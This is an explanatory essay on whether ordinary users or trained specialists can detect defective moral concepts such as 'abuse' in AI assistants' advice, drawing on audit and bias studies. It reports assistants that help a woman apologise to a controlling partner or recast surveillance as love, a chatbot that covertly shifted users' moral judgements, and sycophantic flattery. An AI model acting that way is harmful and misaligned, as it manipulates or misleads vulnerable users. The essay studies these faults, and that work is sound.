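# Who can detect defects in an AI system's moral and social concepts: ordinary users or specialist evaluators

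## What a defective value-laden concept is, and what it means to detect one

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about their marriages, jobs and health, and many of the answers depend on value-laden concepts such as abuse, fairness, consent and disability. If an assistant draws the boundaries of one of these concepts badly, its advice can do harm even though each sentence looks reasonable. One broad view is that ordinary users can detect such a defect, since they speak the language and have to live with the advice. The other is that detecting it takes training, such as that of social workers, social scientists or philosophers. Which view is right matters to developers because user ratings are cheap and plentiful, while specialists' time is expensive and scarce.

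### Concepts that describe and judge

Philosophers divide evaluative words into thin and thick. Thin words, such as "good" and "wrong", are used to evaluate something but reveal little else about it. Thick words also carry substantial description, and Vayrynen's *Thick Ethical Concepts* (2016) counts kind, tactful, selfish and cruel among them. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) gives the example of calling someone selfish for keeping their food to themselves, which both reports what they did and marks it as bad. *Making Intelligence* (2022), an analysis of IQ tests and AI benchmarks, treats the scientific terms "health" and "intelligence" as thick too. The looser term "value-laden concept" covers any concept whose use both describes and evaluates, such as "abuse", "fair" or "extremist".

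There is a long-standing dispute about whether the factual and evaluative parts of a concept like "abuse" can be separated, and the answer affects who can judge its use. If they can be separated, a reviewer could compare a case with a factual checklist and argue about the verdict separately. If they can't, only someone who grasps why people condemn abuse can tell which new cases count as abuse. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) leans towards the second position, holding that evaluative judgements do not reduce to observable features. It also suggests that large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, appear to learn the roles that words play by imitating human text, and so may approximate many evaluative concepts. In this modest sense, a system's concept of abuse is a pattern in its behaviour, made up of the cases it calls abuse and what it recommends after using the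 word. A concept-level defect is a fault in that pattern, as opposed to a false statement or an offensive word.

Framing is a wider phenomenon, which means selecting and naming some aspects of a matter so that one reading or judgement of it comes more easily. The same midnight call from a mother to her son can be described as "checking in" or "checking up". In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured framing in AI advice with 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator admits to misconduct, such as invading a partner's privacy or controlling the money. They sent each scenario to ten models twice, once with a male narrator and once with a female one. In the scenarios about couples, the replies put the whole blame on the narrator about 23 percentage points more often when the narrator was a man, while women received more therapeutic wording. Another language model scored the replies,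 so the exact figures are less certain than they look. Neither reply in a pair has to contain an error for the pair to show a double standard.

### One question, three words

Suppose a user writes that her boyfriend goes through her phone most evenings and thinks couples should have no secrets. She asks whether this is normal. An assistant might call it "a boundary issue", "controlling" or "abuse", and a sympathetic friend might use any of the three.

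Calling phone-checking "a boundary issue" groups it with reading over someone's shoulder or turning up unannounced. The label implies that the couple never drew a clear line, that both of them are partly responsible, and that they should talk about it. A woman who accepts this description of her partner's behavior will pick a calm moment and explain what she wants to keep private. That is good advice with many partners, but if hers punishes refusal, the talk alerts him that she has begun to resist.

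Calling him "controlling" shifts the fault to him. It also describes a tendency, which one evening cannot establish, so she looks for other signs of it, such as whether he also wants her location, her bank statements, or an account of whom she met for lunch. She is more likely to tell a friend or a counsellor before she tries to negotiate. But the word doesn't specify how serious the problem is, since people also use it for mothers they still visit at Christmas.

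Calling it "abuse" when a man looks through his partner's phone puts the act in the same category as hitting her, and implies a victim and a wrongdoer. It then seems natural to suggest a helpline, a safety plan and perhaps leaving the relationship. Specialists would recognise the classification. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) compiles 17 types of technology-facilitated abuse from the research literature, including monitoring, tracking and access to personal data without consent, and lists physical inspection of a device among the means. Yet a single glance at an unlocked screen would also fit that list if it were read literally. If that is all that happened and the woman takes the word at full strength, she may leave her partner, or accuse him in front of others, over very little.

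A fact-checker would find no errors in any of the three answers. They agree about what happened, and it is true that couples differ over privacy, that talking helps many of them, and that specialists treat monitoring a partner as a form of abuse. The answers differ in which of these truths they include and in what the user may conclude from the chosen word. Some philosophers of language hold that understanding a word means knowing both when it applies and what follows once it does. Fact-checking tests neither, because it compares sentences with the record without examining the choice of words.

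Assistants vary on a case very near this one. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) scripted a message from a woman whose partner wants to track her phone's location, and who asks for help with a letter apologising for having refused. They put it to seven assistants in nine languages, varying the partner's stated motive and his distress, and collected 3,528 replies. This is comparative testing, which means putting matched questions to a system, or the same question to several systems, and comparing the answers. The researchers scored whether the assistant wrote the letter, and whether it named the situation as control, pushed back on her self-blame and affirmed her right to decide. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to write the letter in every language. The other five systems declined outright in 70 percent of English replies and 20 percent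 of Chinese ones.

However, those five systems named the control almost as often in Chinese as in English (60 percent of replies against 64) when the partner's only stated motive was affection. In Chinese, they often failed to follow this with the refusal it called for. Chang and colleagues separate labelling a situation from acting on the label, which matters for anyone who inspects answers. A reviewer who searched the replies for the word "control" would have passed many in which the assistant went on to help the woman give in. The finding rests on one vignette and one task, and location tracking is not quite the same act as reading someone's messages, but the fault is still in how the systems handle a concept, which is the kind of fault at issue here.

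### Changing a concept on purpose

A dictionary cannot settle which of the three words the assistant ought to use. Philosophers call the assessment and deliberate revision of concepts conceptual engineering. Hopster et al. (2023), in *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology*, illustrate it with Pluto. Better instruments revealed many objects of roughly Pluto's size in the outer solar system, and astronomers expected to find hundreds more. They could accept hundreds of planets or redefine "planet". The International Astronomical Union redefined it, and Pluto was no longer a planet, though Pluto itself had not changed. Hopster et al. distinguish three stages in such a case: a challenge to the concept, a decision about what to do, and the work of getting people to adopt the result. At the second stage, they ask who should take part and whether a body of experts may decide alone.

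Technology often challenges existing concepts. It may produce something for which people have no concept, or something to which two rival concepts seem to apply. Hopster et al. add a third possibility, misalignment, in which people still apply their existing concepts easily, but those concepts fail to express the values they would endorse on reflection. An example would be a smooth, polite answer about "boundaries" to a woman under surveillance. Hopster et al. cite Guido Löhr, a philosopher of technology, who observes that such disruptions usually affect clusters of related concepts together. A disruption to "abuse", for instance, also affects "consent", "privacy" and "trust". They also cite Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven, who proposed making conceptual engineering part of value-sensitive design, a method for building ethical values into a technology while engineers are still developing it.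 A design team using this approach would examine what it means by "privacy" before trying to protect it.

At a conference in July, Wang (2026) argued that AI models are themselves conceptual engineers. She claims that when certain machine-learning models make predictions, they construct social concepts that differ from human ones because of unavoidable trade-offs in development, and that these concepts can then replace the human ones. Her abstract reports no measurements and concerns predictive models, so applying her argument to chat assistants requires a further inference. "Engineer" also overstates the role of a system that revises a concept without anyone having decided that it should. But if she is right about the replacement, defects become harder to detect over time, because users who have learned to say "boundary issue" from their assistants will not find it odd when they hear it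 again.

### Five defects

The simplest defect is a concept that covers too little or too much. A concept of abuse limited to physical violence, for example, leaves out controlling a partner through their phone. Chang and colleagues cite research finding that people in Chinese contexts often define violence this narrowly and see possessive control as devotion. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), a collection of social media posts for testing whether models recognise a crisis, defines "child abuse" as harm or risk to a minor from an adult. By that definition, an assistant that called a fight between two thirteen-year-olds child abuse would be applying the term too broadly, and might trigger reporting duties meant for a different danger.

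A concept may have the right boundaries and still be centred on a stereotype. If a system's typical case of abuse is a husband who hits his wife, it will quickly label similar cases as abuse, but when a wife searches her husband's phone, it will use a milder word or take longer to call it abuse. A concept like this could explain the gap between male and female narrators in *Harsher on Male?*, but so could a general leniency towards women, and the study's design gives no way to separate the two explanations.

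Some words imply praise or blame that nobody has argued for. Calling a boyfriend "protective" both describes him and expresses approval, while calling him "toxic" condemns him with hardly any description. Chang and colleagues counted replies in which the assistant itself recast surveillance as love. The share of such replies was highest in Chinese, at 10 percent, though human coders had not separately validated the measure.

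The fourth defect is harder to trace to a particular word. Many value-laden concepts have several defensible readings, and an assistant goes wrong when it presents one of them as the word's only meaning. Hopster et al. use the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and the competing conceptions of it. People who share the concept of justice hold different conceptions of what it requires. Similarly, some people think that abuse requires fear or a sustained pattern, and others that monitoring without consent is enough. An assistant that hides this disagreement is at fault even if its own reading is the best available. Researchers can make the same mistake. Si and colleagues had language models screen their draft scenarios and keep those that showed a "clear boundary violation or unreasonable pressure". The scenarios included financial control and mild physical violence, so the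 screening criterion used the gentlest of the three words for acts that many people would call abuse.

Finally, a needed concept may be missing. In coercive control, as Chang and colleagues describe it, one partner monitors the other, isolates them and sets rules, until over time they have little freedom left. Decades of advocacy gave the pattern its name and made it visible. Someone without the concept can describe many small incidents but has no word for the pattern they form, a lack that the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice. An assistant without the concept can describe the situation only as jealousy, quarrels or "trust issues". But a missing concept is easy to confuse with one that a system applies unreliably. In Hindi, the five less consistent systems that Chang and colleagues tested named the control in 83 percent of replies when the partner claimed to be protecting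 the woman, but in only 40 percent when he explained that an ex had cheated on him. The systems plainly had the concept but often failed to apply it when the partner gave a sympathetic excuse.

One poor answer can fit several of these descriptions. If an assistant calls a boyfriend's months of surveillance a "boundary issue", its concept of abuse may be too narrow, it may lack the concept of coercive control, or it may have sound versions of both concepts but have wrongly accepted the boyfriend's explanation. These problems have different remedies, and a single reply will rarely show which one is needed.

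### Defective by what standard

Calling a concept defective implies that it should be different, and people who agree on every detail of the phone case may still disagree about whether it should be.

Ordinary usage is the natural standard to start with, because an assistant has to speak so that its users understand it. If competent speakers would not call something abuse, there is a real case that the assistant should not either. But usage can itself be defective. Chang and colleagues cite an Indian national survey in which 44 percent of men justified wife-beating in at least one scenario. An assistant that took its standard from these men would match their usage and still have a defective concept. Usage also varies, since a major language spans countries with different norms, and a person writing in it may live in none of those countries.

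Clinicians, lawyers and advocates define the same words more deliberately. *CRADLE Bench* follows clinical guidelines in including emotional manipulation, financial control and coercive behaviour in its definition of domestic violence. The best argument for deferring to such definitions is that they draw on experience with many cases. But they are still open to revision. Byun and colleagues added the category of child abuse only after the first round of labelling, and a psychologist later re-examined 131 of the 600 test posts because two AI models had disagreed with the clinicians' labels. Professional definitions also serve professional purposes, and a clinician deciding whether to file a report needs a more precise definition than a woman wondering whether to worry.

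One way to judge a concept is by what it is for. If the point of "abuse" is to pick out situations where someone needs protection and the usual advice to talk it over may backfire, then a concept that leaves out nightly surveillance does not serve that purpose, whatever speakers or clinicians say. This standard is attractive because evidence can help show whether a concept meets it. But a court needs a concept that justifies punishment and a helpline needs one that gives early warning, and no single boundary serves both well. Hopster et al. report that some scholars doubt whether concepts have functions that anyone can specify substantively.

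The last candidate is justice to the people whom the concept describes. The philosopher Sally Haslanger ties the improvement of concepts to social and political aims of this sort. Chang and colleagues combine justice with expert usage, and they count as best the answer that an advocate for victims of coercive control would give. They concede that the standard is not neutral and that its repertoire is broadly Western, and they did not formally consult survivors. They respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that a good answer also affirms the woman's right to decide, including her right to reject the assistant's reading. This response is fair as far as the woman is concerned, but it leaves out the boyfriend, whom the concept also describes and who has a claim not to be called an abuser on the basis of one side's account.

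The standard used to judge a concept largely determines who can detect a defect in it. If the standard is ordinary usage, competent speakers are the authority, and a specialist who disagrees with all of them has misunderstood the word. Under an expert-usage standard, a lay user who disagrees with the profession is wrong by definition. Only the standards of purpose and justice leave open who is better placed to detect a defect, because neither speakers nor professionals can claim to know in advance how a word will affect people. Some of the dispute over whether users can detect these defects is probably about which standard to apply.

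### Noticing, diagnosing, resisting

"Detecting" a defect can mean noticing it, diagnosing it or resisting it. The woman with the phone may notice that something is wrong with the answer, and that "boundary issue" seems too small a term for what goes on at home. To diagnose the defect, she would have to say what it is, for instance that the phrase describes something one person does to another as a shared misunderstanding. She resists it if the answer doesn't sway her, which can happen without her noticing or diagnosing anything. A user who has already packed her bags will ignore the advice without having found anything wrong with it. Another may feel uneasy, be unable to say why, and have the calm talk with her boyfriend anyway.

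People can fail both to notice a chatbot's influence and to resist it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot moved their judgements in the intended direction, towards strictness or leniency, and the effect was larger two weeks later. The participants remained unaware of the persuasive intent and rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. The experiment bears on defective concepts only by analogy, because the fault was covert persuasion and the chatbot may have used its concepts properly. But it shows that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that an answer had no effect.

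This report also distinguishes lay users from specialist evaluators. A lay user has no training in evaluating the system or in the subject at hand; a tax lawyer asking about her marriage is a lay user. A specialist evaluator has training in judging the concept in question, as a practitioner of the field, a social scientist or a philosopher. In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), three coders rated 250 chatbot answers about technology-facilitated abuse. Two had backgrounds in social work and experience in victim advocacy, and the third was a computer scientist with advocacy training. The researchers chose not to automate the rating because judging victim-blaming and respect for autonomy depends on subtle readings of context. Despite their training, the coders differed on how far an answer respected the user's voice and choice, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36, where 1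 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Affected people are those to whom the concept is applied, and they may belong to either group or to neither. The boyfriend is affected, although he never opened the chat. A social worker who once lived with a controlling partner is both a specialist and an affected person, and we can't tell from her verdict alone whether it came from professional knowledge or personal experience.

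### The missing experiment

A direct test would plant a known concept-level defect in some of an assistant's answers, leave others sound, and compare how often lay users, affected people and specialists find it. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have done this. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) comes closest. It took 400 social scenarios with a moral label, altered the reasoning a model gave for its verdict, varied the tone, and measured whether users caught the errors. The planted faults were in the argument, however, and an argument can rely on a defective concept without containing a faulty step. Prakash and colleagues had both researchers and 114 survivors assess AI answers, but the researchers judged accuracy, completeness and safety, while the survivors judged whether they could act on the advice, so their verdicts do not measure the same skill.

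Studies of political slant, loaded wording and sycophancy therefore provide only indirect evidence of whether people can detect defective concepts, and some are more relevant than others. People's success at spotting slant probably overstates how well they would detect a defective concept. A reader who follows politics can guess what the other side would have said, but a concept such as "boundary issue" has no organised opposition to suggest an alternative. Loaded wording is a closer substitute because unearned evaluation is one of the five defects, but a concept can be too narrow even when it is expressed in mild language.

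Sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user when that is not warranted, is further from a conceptual defect, because an assistant may have a sound concept of abuse and drop it to please the user. When Chang and colleagues made the partner in their prompts more distressed and the woman more frightened of losing him, the five less consistent systems named the partner's control in 73 percent of replies, up from 65, where sycophancy might have led them to name it less. Yet in Hindi and Chinese the same systems endorsed the woman's self-blame or described the tracking as devotion in 49 percent of replies, on a measure that lacked separate human validation. A system can therefore resist emotional pressure and still have the wrong idea of what is happening to the user.

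## The case that ordinary users and affected people can see the defects

Much of the case for ordinary users rests on what they know about their own situations. A woman whose boyfriend goes through her phone knows what happens when she tells him no, which nobody testing an assistant at an AI company knows. Defenders of this case also argue that people can tell when a description of them is wrong, that anyone who speaks a language is a competent judge of its moral words, and that millions of users will come across faults that a small team would miss.

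### Situations that testers do not foresee

Experts usually audit a system by sending it many queries and studying the replies. In a "sock puppet" audit, for example, they write programs that pose as different kinds of user. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) point out in *End-User Audits* that technical experts can test only the hypotheses that occur to them, while users see effects in situations that auditors never test. A tester examining an assistant's concept of abuse might write fifty prompts about husbands and wives and none about an aunt who keeps her niece's passport "for safety", but a niece in that situation will ask the assistant about it.

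DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) note in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* that expert auditors may also miss harms because they lack the cultural background or experience to recognise them, or because some behaviour appears only when people use a system in ways its makers did not expect.

Assistants that remember their users are harder to audit. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that such systems adjust their tone, framing, assumptions and normative stance to each person. An auditor who opens a blank account may therefore be examining behaviour that few regular users meet. Cha reports no new experiment and considers only "experiential" harms, which users can identify and report feeling bad about. A woman reassured by the phrase "boundary issue" has no bad feeling to report. Users are present when the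 defect appears, but a further argument is needed to show that they notice it.

### Knowing when a description is wrong

Standpoint theory offers such an argument. Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed it in the 1980s, drawing on Marx's idea that workers' position lets them understand capitalism in a way that owners' does not. The theory holds that people in a subordinate social position can learn things about the arrangement that those who benefit from it tend to miss. They have to learn the official account of their lives to get by, but they also know what their lives are actually like. A live-in nanny understands what her employers mean when they call her "part of the family", but she also knows how many evenings she has worked unpaid because of that idea, which her employers may never have counted.

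Popular versions of the theory tend to leave out its proviso that the insight must be achieved through reflection, usually in the company of others in the same position. Being a nanny does not supply it automatically. Miranda Fricker's best-known example of hermeneutical injustice illustrates this. In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could not name what had happened, gave her reasons as personal, and lost the claim. She had noticed the wrong from the start, but she and other women with similar stories had to meet before they could diagnose it and settle on the term "sexual harassment".

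In *Surfacing and Applying Meaning*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten LGBTQ+ people in Taiwan about social media, then designed and tested a supportive chatbot with other participants. Participants used theory to reinterpret hostile posts about people like them, and looked to others to confirm their own experience. The interviews also suggested that many people do not know that helpful concepts exist. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research on a bisexual forum whose members developed their own terms, jokes and stories because they found no place for themselves in mainstream talk. These findings concern hostile or ignorant people rather than faulty assistants, but they support the claim that affected people correct the concepts others apply to them, usually with help from others.

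Affected people also disagree with one another, and the same person can change her mind. Cha cites research in which a GPT model more often recommended *Black Panther* to users whose names suggested that they were Black. One such user may be pleased and another may see a stereotype, without either misunderstanding the reply. Cha also imagines a user who enjoys an assistant's suggestions of food from her own culture but finds them reductive after learning how such suggestions can stereotype people. A company that appoints a few community members as official raters will have to decide how to handle both disagreements and changes of mind.

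Standpoint theory is especially hard to apply to the phone case because the two people affected give conflicting accounts. The theory favours whoever is in the subordinate position. That is the woman if her boyfriend controls her, but the choice between "boundary issue" and "abuse" is meant to settle whether he does.

### Competence in ordinary words

Someone who has never been in a relationship like hers may still be able to judge the assistant's answer because they know English. The meaning of "cruel" depends at least partly on how people use the word, so people who use it competently can also tell when someone has misused it. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave the classic defence of this view. He argued that ordinary words preserve distinctions that generations of speakers have found worth drawing, and that these are likely to be sounder than the ones a theorist thinks up in an afternoon.

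The argument is stronger for moral words than for many others. People will defer to a chemist about whether a ring is gold, but they don't need an expert to tell them whether a joke was cruel. "Abuse" lies somewhere between the two, since it is an everyday word that lawyers and clinicians have also defined for their own work.

This kind of competence resembles a native speaker's ear for grammar. Most English speakers immediately hear that "a red big car" is wrong, but few can state the rule for adjective order. Similarly, a user may sense that "boundary issue" understates what happened without being able to say why. The argument is therefore much better support for the claim that users can notice defects than for the claim that they can diagnose them.

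Ordinary usage can itself be defective, however, as the Indian survey on wife-beating suggests. Austin accepted that ordinary language could be improved, and claimed only that inquiry should begin with it. People who use a word well may also fail to notice when a fluent adviser misuses it. A woman who would never have thought of the phrase "boundary issue" may accept it from an assistant because it is good English and fits some quarrels about phones.

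### Rare faults and large numbers

The last argument is that a large number of users can find rare defects that a test team would probably miss. Suppose a defect appears in one conversation out of 10,000. A team that runs 1,000 typical test conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of encountering it. If a million users have one conversation each, about a hundred will encounter it. If one in fifty of those users notices the defect and reports it, the company can expect two reports and has about an 86 percent chance of receiving at least one.

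In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that contain the defect, *q* the share of people encountering it who notice and report it, and *N* the number of conversations, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *pq*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Large groups of users find rare defects because a large *N* makes up for a small *p*, but it makes up for a small *q* only to a point. If one person in 5,000 notices the defect, the chance of a report from the same million conversations falls to about 2 percent, and if nobody can notice it, the chance is zero however many users there are. The argument therefore assumes that users can notice the defect, which the other arguments are meant to establish.

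Users also complain about answers that have nothing wrong with them. If one user in a thousand does so, the two valid reports will be mixed in with about a thousand mistaken ones, and someone has to tell them apart.

### From a suspicion to public pressure

Ordinary people sometimes detect and investigate a system's faults while using it. Hong Shen and her co-authors named this "everyday algorithm auditing" in 2021, and their evidence was a set of real cases. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes how users in those cases came together without an organiser to form and test hypotheses about a system.

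An audit by users begins when someone sees a result that looks odd. This first suspicion may be only a vague impression, especially among people who know little about algorithms, according to *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (2024). In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's cropped photo previews seemed to keep white faces and cut out Black ones.

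Next, the person posts the result, and others try to reproduce it. Twitter users ran the cropping tool on many different images, posted results for and against the suspicion, and proposed explanations. The results against it mattered as much as those for it, because a single crop might have depended on the lighting or the background. No one had to be in charge, and participants may not even share a goal, as *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) observes. One may want an apology while another enjoys the puzzle.

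Once enough people have seen examples of a defect, journalists take an interest and the company has to respond. Users noticed a fault in Twitter's cropping tool, and the evidence they gathered forced the company to remedy it. Twitter's researchers tested the tool and found a modest preference for white faces, and in 2021 the company offered prizes to members of the public who could find further biases in it.

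But public pressure can build even when no one has confirmed the fault. DeVos and colleagues count as one of the users' successes the case of customers who alleged that the Apple Card set lower credit limits for women. New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. The customers had noticed a real difference between spouses' credit limits but, at least by the regulator's account, were wrong about its cause.

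### How people look for harm

DeVos and colleagues studied how users find harmful bias. They recruited 23 people and watched each of them spend about an hour searching Google Images for signs of it while thinking aloud. The participants then kept a diary for 14 days, recording problems they found, either by searching or by chance, in any system they used. Finally, some of them met in groups to discuss the cases.

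The diaries yielded 160 reports with supporting evidence, about seven per person, on matters including race, age, body type, disability and religion. DeVos and colleagues divide the process into three stages: people get an idea of where to look, work out whether what they have found is harmful, and then act on it or wish they could. People relied heavily on personal experience in the first two stages. They looked for biases they had suffered or seen elsewhere, and group discussion helped them interpret what they found.

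This is good evidence that lay people can find harm when asked to. Their accuracy is less clear, because participants earned five dollars per diary entry, up to thirty dollars, and the study had no independent standard for deciding which reports were right. DeVos and colleagues avoided defining harm strictly because they wanted to learn what participants would count as harm. None of the volunteers described themselves as very conservative, so some kinds of complaint may be missing. If people look for the harms they know from experience, a group of users will tend to miss harms that none of its members has suffered.

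Companies have begun to seek out reports like these. Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had tried to involve users in auditing, and worked with them on designs for a better process. The practitioners wanted to understand how problems felt to users and to make up for their own teams' blind spots. They also wanted evidence for arguments with colleagues, because a customer complaint can sway a manager whom a fairness team has failed to persuade.

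Practitioners had trouble finding auditors with the relevant identities and experiences. Without guidance, users could search unproductively, but guidance from the team could pass on the blind spots that users were supposed to correct. Having many users helps to find faults, but a majority vote can hide the bias that an audit is meant to find. If a hundred people rate a label and only the five it describes object, the majority will have judged the label harmless. Some practitioners also worried that inviting users to document their company's mistakes would bring bad publicity.

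Generative AI changes the task of finding defects because an image generator or an assistant can give a different answer each time. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users compare outputs side by side, see what others have found, and write reports that developers can act on. In a three-week study, 45 users audited an image generator with the tool, and seeing outputs side by side helped them notice problems. In an earlier pilot, most users had not drawn on their own identity or experience until the researchers told them to, as the proviso in standpoint theory would predict.

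### Ten thousand judges of political slant

The largest test of lay judgement concerns politics. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies, on topics such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and transgender rights. Americans then compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written which. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, or about 18 each.

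On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democratic and Republican respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, adds that Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was about four times that of Google's, which on average respondents could barely distinguish from neutral. When the researchers told models to answer neutrally, respondents perceived less slant and rated the answers as better.

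The parties agreed more about the direction of the slant than about its size, which Republicans rated larger. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round of the research, covering the major models available by late summer 2025, in which Democrats saw a left slant in three of five models. That agreement is weaker, but still more than partisanship alone would produce, because Democrats have no obvious motive to call an answer too favourable to their own party. Respondents were probably reacting to something in the text.

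A 2026 *Washington Post* investigation, summarised by The Decoder, reached a similar result by a different method. The newspaper put political questions to six leading models and examined which side's arguments each reply contained. Four-fifths of GPT-5.5's replies gave only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent of cases. The investigation tested newer models than the lay respondents had rated, so it could not check their ratings directly, but it also found that Google's model was the exception.

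One answer in the 2025 study came close to a defect in a concept. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba said that ending the death penalty "promotes fairness". Supporters of the death penalty also appeal to fairness when they say that a murderer should not get to keep what he took from someone else. The answer presented one conception of fairness as the only one, and respondents rated it as left-leaning. But it also left out victims' families and deterrence, and the rating does not show which of these faults respondents noticed.

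The study's design also made slant easier to notice than it is in ordinary use. The researchers told people to look for it and gave them a second answer for comparison, whereas someone asking an assistant about the death penalty gets one answer and no warning. Hall also concedes that an answer may seem neutral to people and still be wrong. Still, the study shows that lay people can judge the slant of a text with some consistency across party lines. It also found that language models predicted these judgements poorly, so a company that wants to know what users perceive still has to ask them.

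### Faults that do not fit in a screenshot

Sceptics can accept all of this and still object that in each of the famous cases, someone could show the fault to a stranger in a few seconds. A cropped photograph or two spouses' credit limits needed little explanation, and neither did the absurd flattery that users posted after OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025. But a screenshot of an assistant calling phone-checking "a boundary issue" shows a paragraph that seems kind and sensible. To explain what is wrong with it, the woman would have to describe her evenings at home and then argue about where abuse begins.

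This weakens each step of an everyday audit. Fewer people become suspicious in the first place, because nothing looks odd. Shared testing is harder because other people's assistants will word the reply differently, and their boyfriends are different. She may also not want to post the conversation, especially where her boyfriend could read it.

Users have often caught flawed concepts, including some that only a pattern of results could reveal. DeVos and colleagues recall the discovery that a Google Images search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned mostly pictures of Black women, while "professional hairstyles" did not. The fault lay in how the system applied the word "unprofessional", which both describes and condemns. Two searches were enough to expose this, although no single picture was false or offensive.

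People are especially quick to contest the words that others use for their own group, and Lam and colleagues built a tool, IndieLabel, that lets them do so systematically. It predicts how a particular user would label a large set of online comments and shows where those labels differ from the output of an automated toxicity detector. The user can then explore the disagreements and write an audit report. *End-User Audits* describes a trial in which 17 people without technical training used the tool to examine a widely used toxicity model. They found faults that formal audits had already identified, as well as others that had received little notice. The model too often flagged slurs that the groups concerned had reclaimed, and it missed veiled forms of hate.

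Lay users found these defects in a concept of toxicity, which was too broad in one place and too narrow in another. However, there were only seventeen users, and the tool helped them a great deal. A toxicity model also gives an explicit verdict on every comment, which a user can accept or reject, whereas an assistant can avoid the word "abuse" and never give a verdict that anyone could dispute.

Affected people have also corrected concepts that specialists endorsed. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, when their professional association removed it from its diagnostic manual after three years of protest by gay activists. No single example could have shown that the classification was wrong. The activists had allies inside psychology, notably Evelyn Hooker, whose research in the 1950s found that experts could not tell gay men from straight men from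 their personality test results. But it was largely the people given the diagnosis who kept insisting it was a mistake until the profession voted.

They could do this because they already knew that the diagnosis was about them. When a label names a group, its members can usually object to it. But a woman who has accepted that she and her boyfriend have "a boundary issue" does not think the word "abuse" might apply to her, so she has no reason to look for others in her position. The people most likely to object on her behalf are those who have left a relationship like hers and have since come to call it abuse.

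## The case that specialists are needed

Supporters of specialist review argue that some users accept a bad description of their lives and so never complain about it. In their view, the concepts users think with can keep them from noticing some defects, even if they know the situation first-hand and have a good ear for English. Supporters also argue that judging concepts is a skill that improves with training, and that professionals such as counsellors have seen how particular kinds of advice affect people.

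### Wrongs without a name

Much of this case rests on Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker says people suffer this injustice when they lack a concept they need because they had little part in making their society's shared concepts. For example, the concept of sexual harassment was missing in the early 1970s, when men dominated law, journalism and politics, and the usual words for a boss's advances, such as "flirting", suited the bosses. A patient whose disease medicine does not yet understand also suffers for lack of a concept, but Fricker counts that as bad luck because nobody's lack of power caused it.

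Neither Carmita Wood nor the Cornell professor who molested her had the concept of sexual harassment, but only Wood needed it. An AI assistant trained on the writing of 1974 would have had plenty of material on flirting and office romance, and might have advised her to be tactful. Most users at the time would have found nothing odd in that advice. Having many users does little to expose a gap like this, because they all lack the same concept.

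Still, Wood had noticed the wrong without having the concept for it. An assistant might have left her worse off by replacing her unease with a ready description.

### Injustice in generated text and images

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends Fricker's theory to AI systems that produce text and pictures. Fricker distinguishes two kinds of injustice. In testimonial injustice, people disbelieve a speaker because of prejudice against her group. After Flint, Michigan, switched its water supply to a polluted river, residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage, but officials dismissed them until academic researchers found lead. In hermeneutical injustice, people are harmed because their society lacks the concepts to make sense of their experience. Transgender people have often faced this in societies with little understanding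 of gender variance, and have lost healthcare, jobs and housing as a result.

Kay and colleagues then describe two ways generative AI can contribute to each kind of injustice. A system amplifies testimonial injustice when it repeats prejudices from its training data. In January 2023, NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, prompted GPT-3.5 for 100 false stories and got 80, including the claim that grieving parents from the Parkland school shooting were hired actors. People can also deliberately use a system to discredit a group, as users of the forum 4chan did when they circulated a guide to making white supremacist images with Microsoft's image generator.

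The hermeneutical forms are closer to a defective concept. One is unequal access to knowledge. Asked about airstrikes on alleged Kurdish militants, GPT-3.5 gave lower death tolls on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. The other is hermeneutical ignorance, in which a system lacks the cultural background to interpret people's experience and so erases or distorts it. Kay and colleagues illustrate it with images from the image generator Midjourney that show Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors posing for group selfies with broad, modern American smiles, and Spanish conquistadors smiling alongside Aztec warriors.

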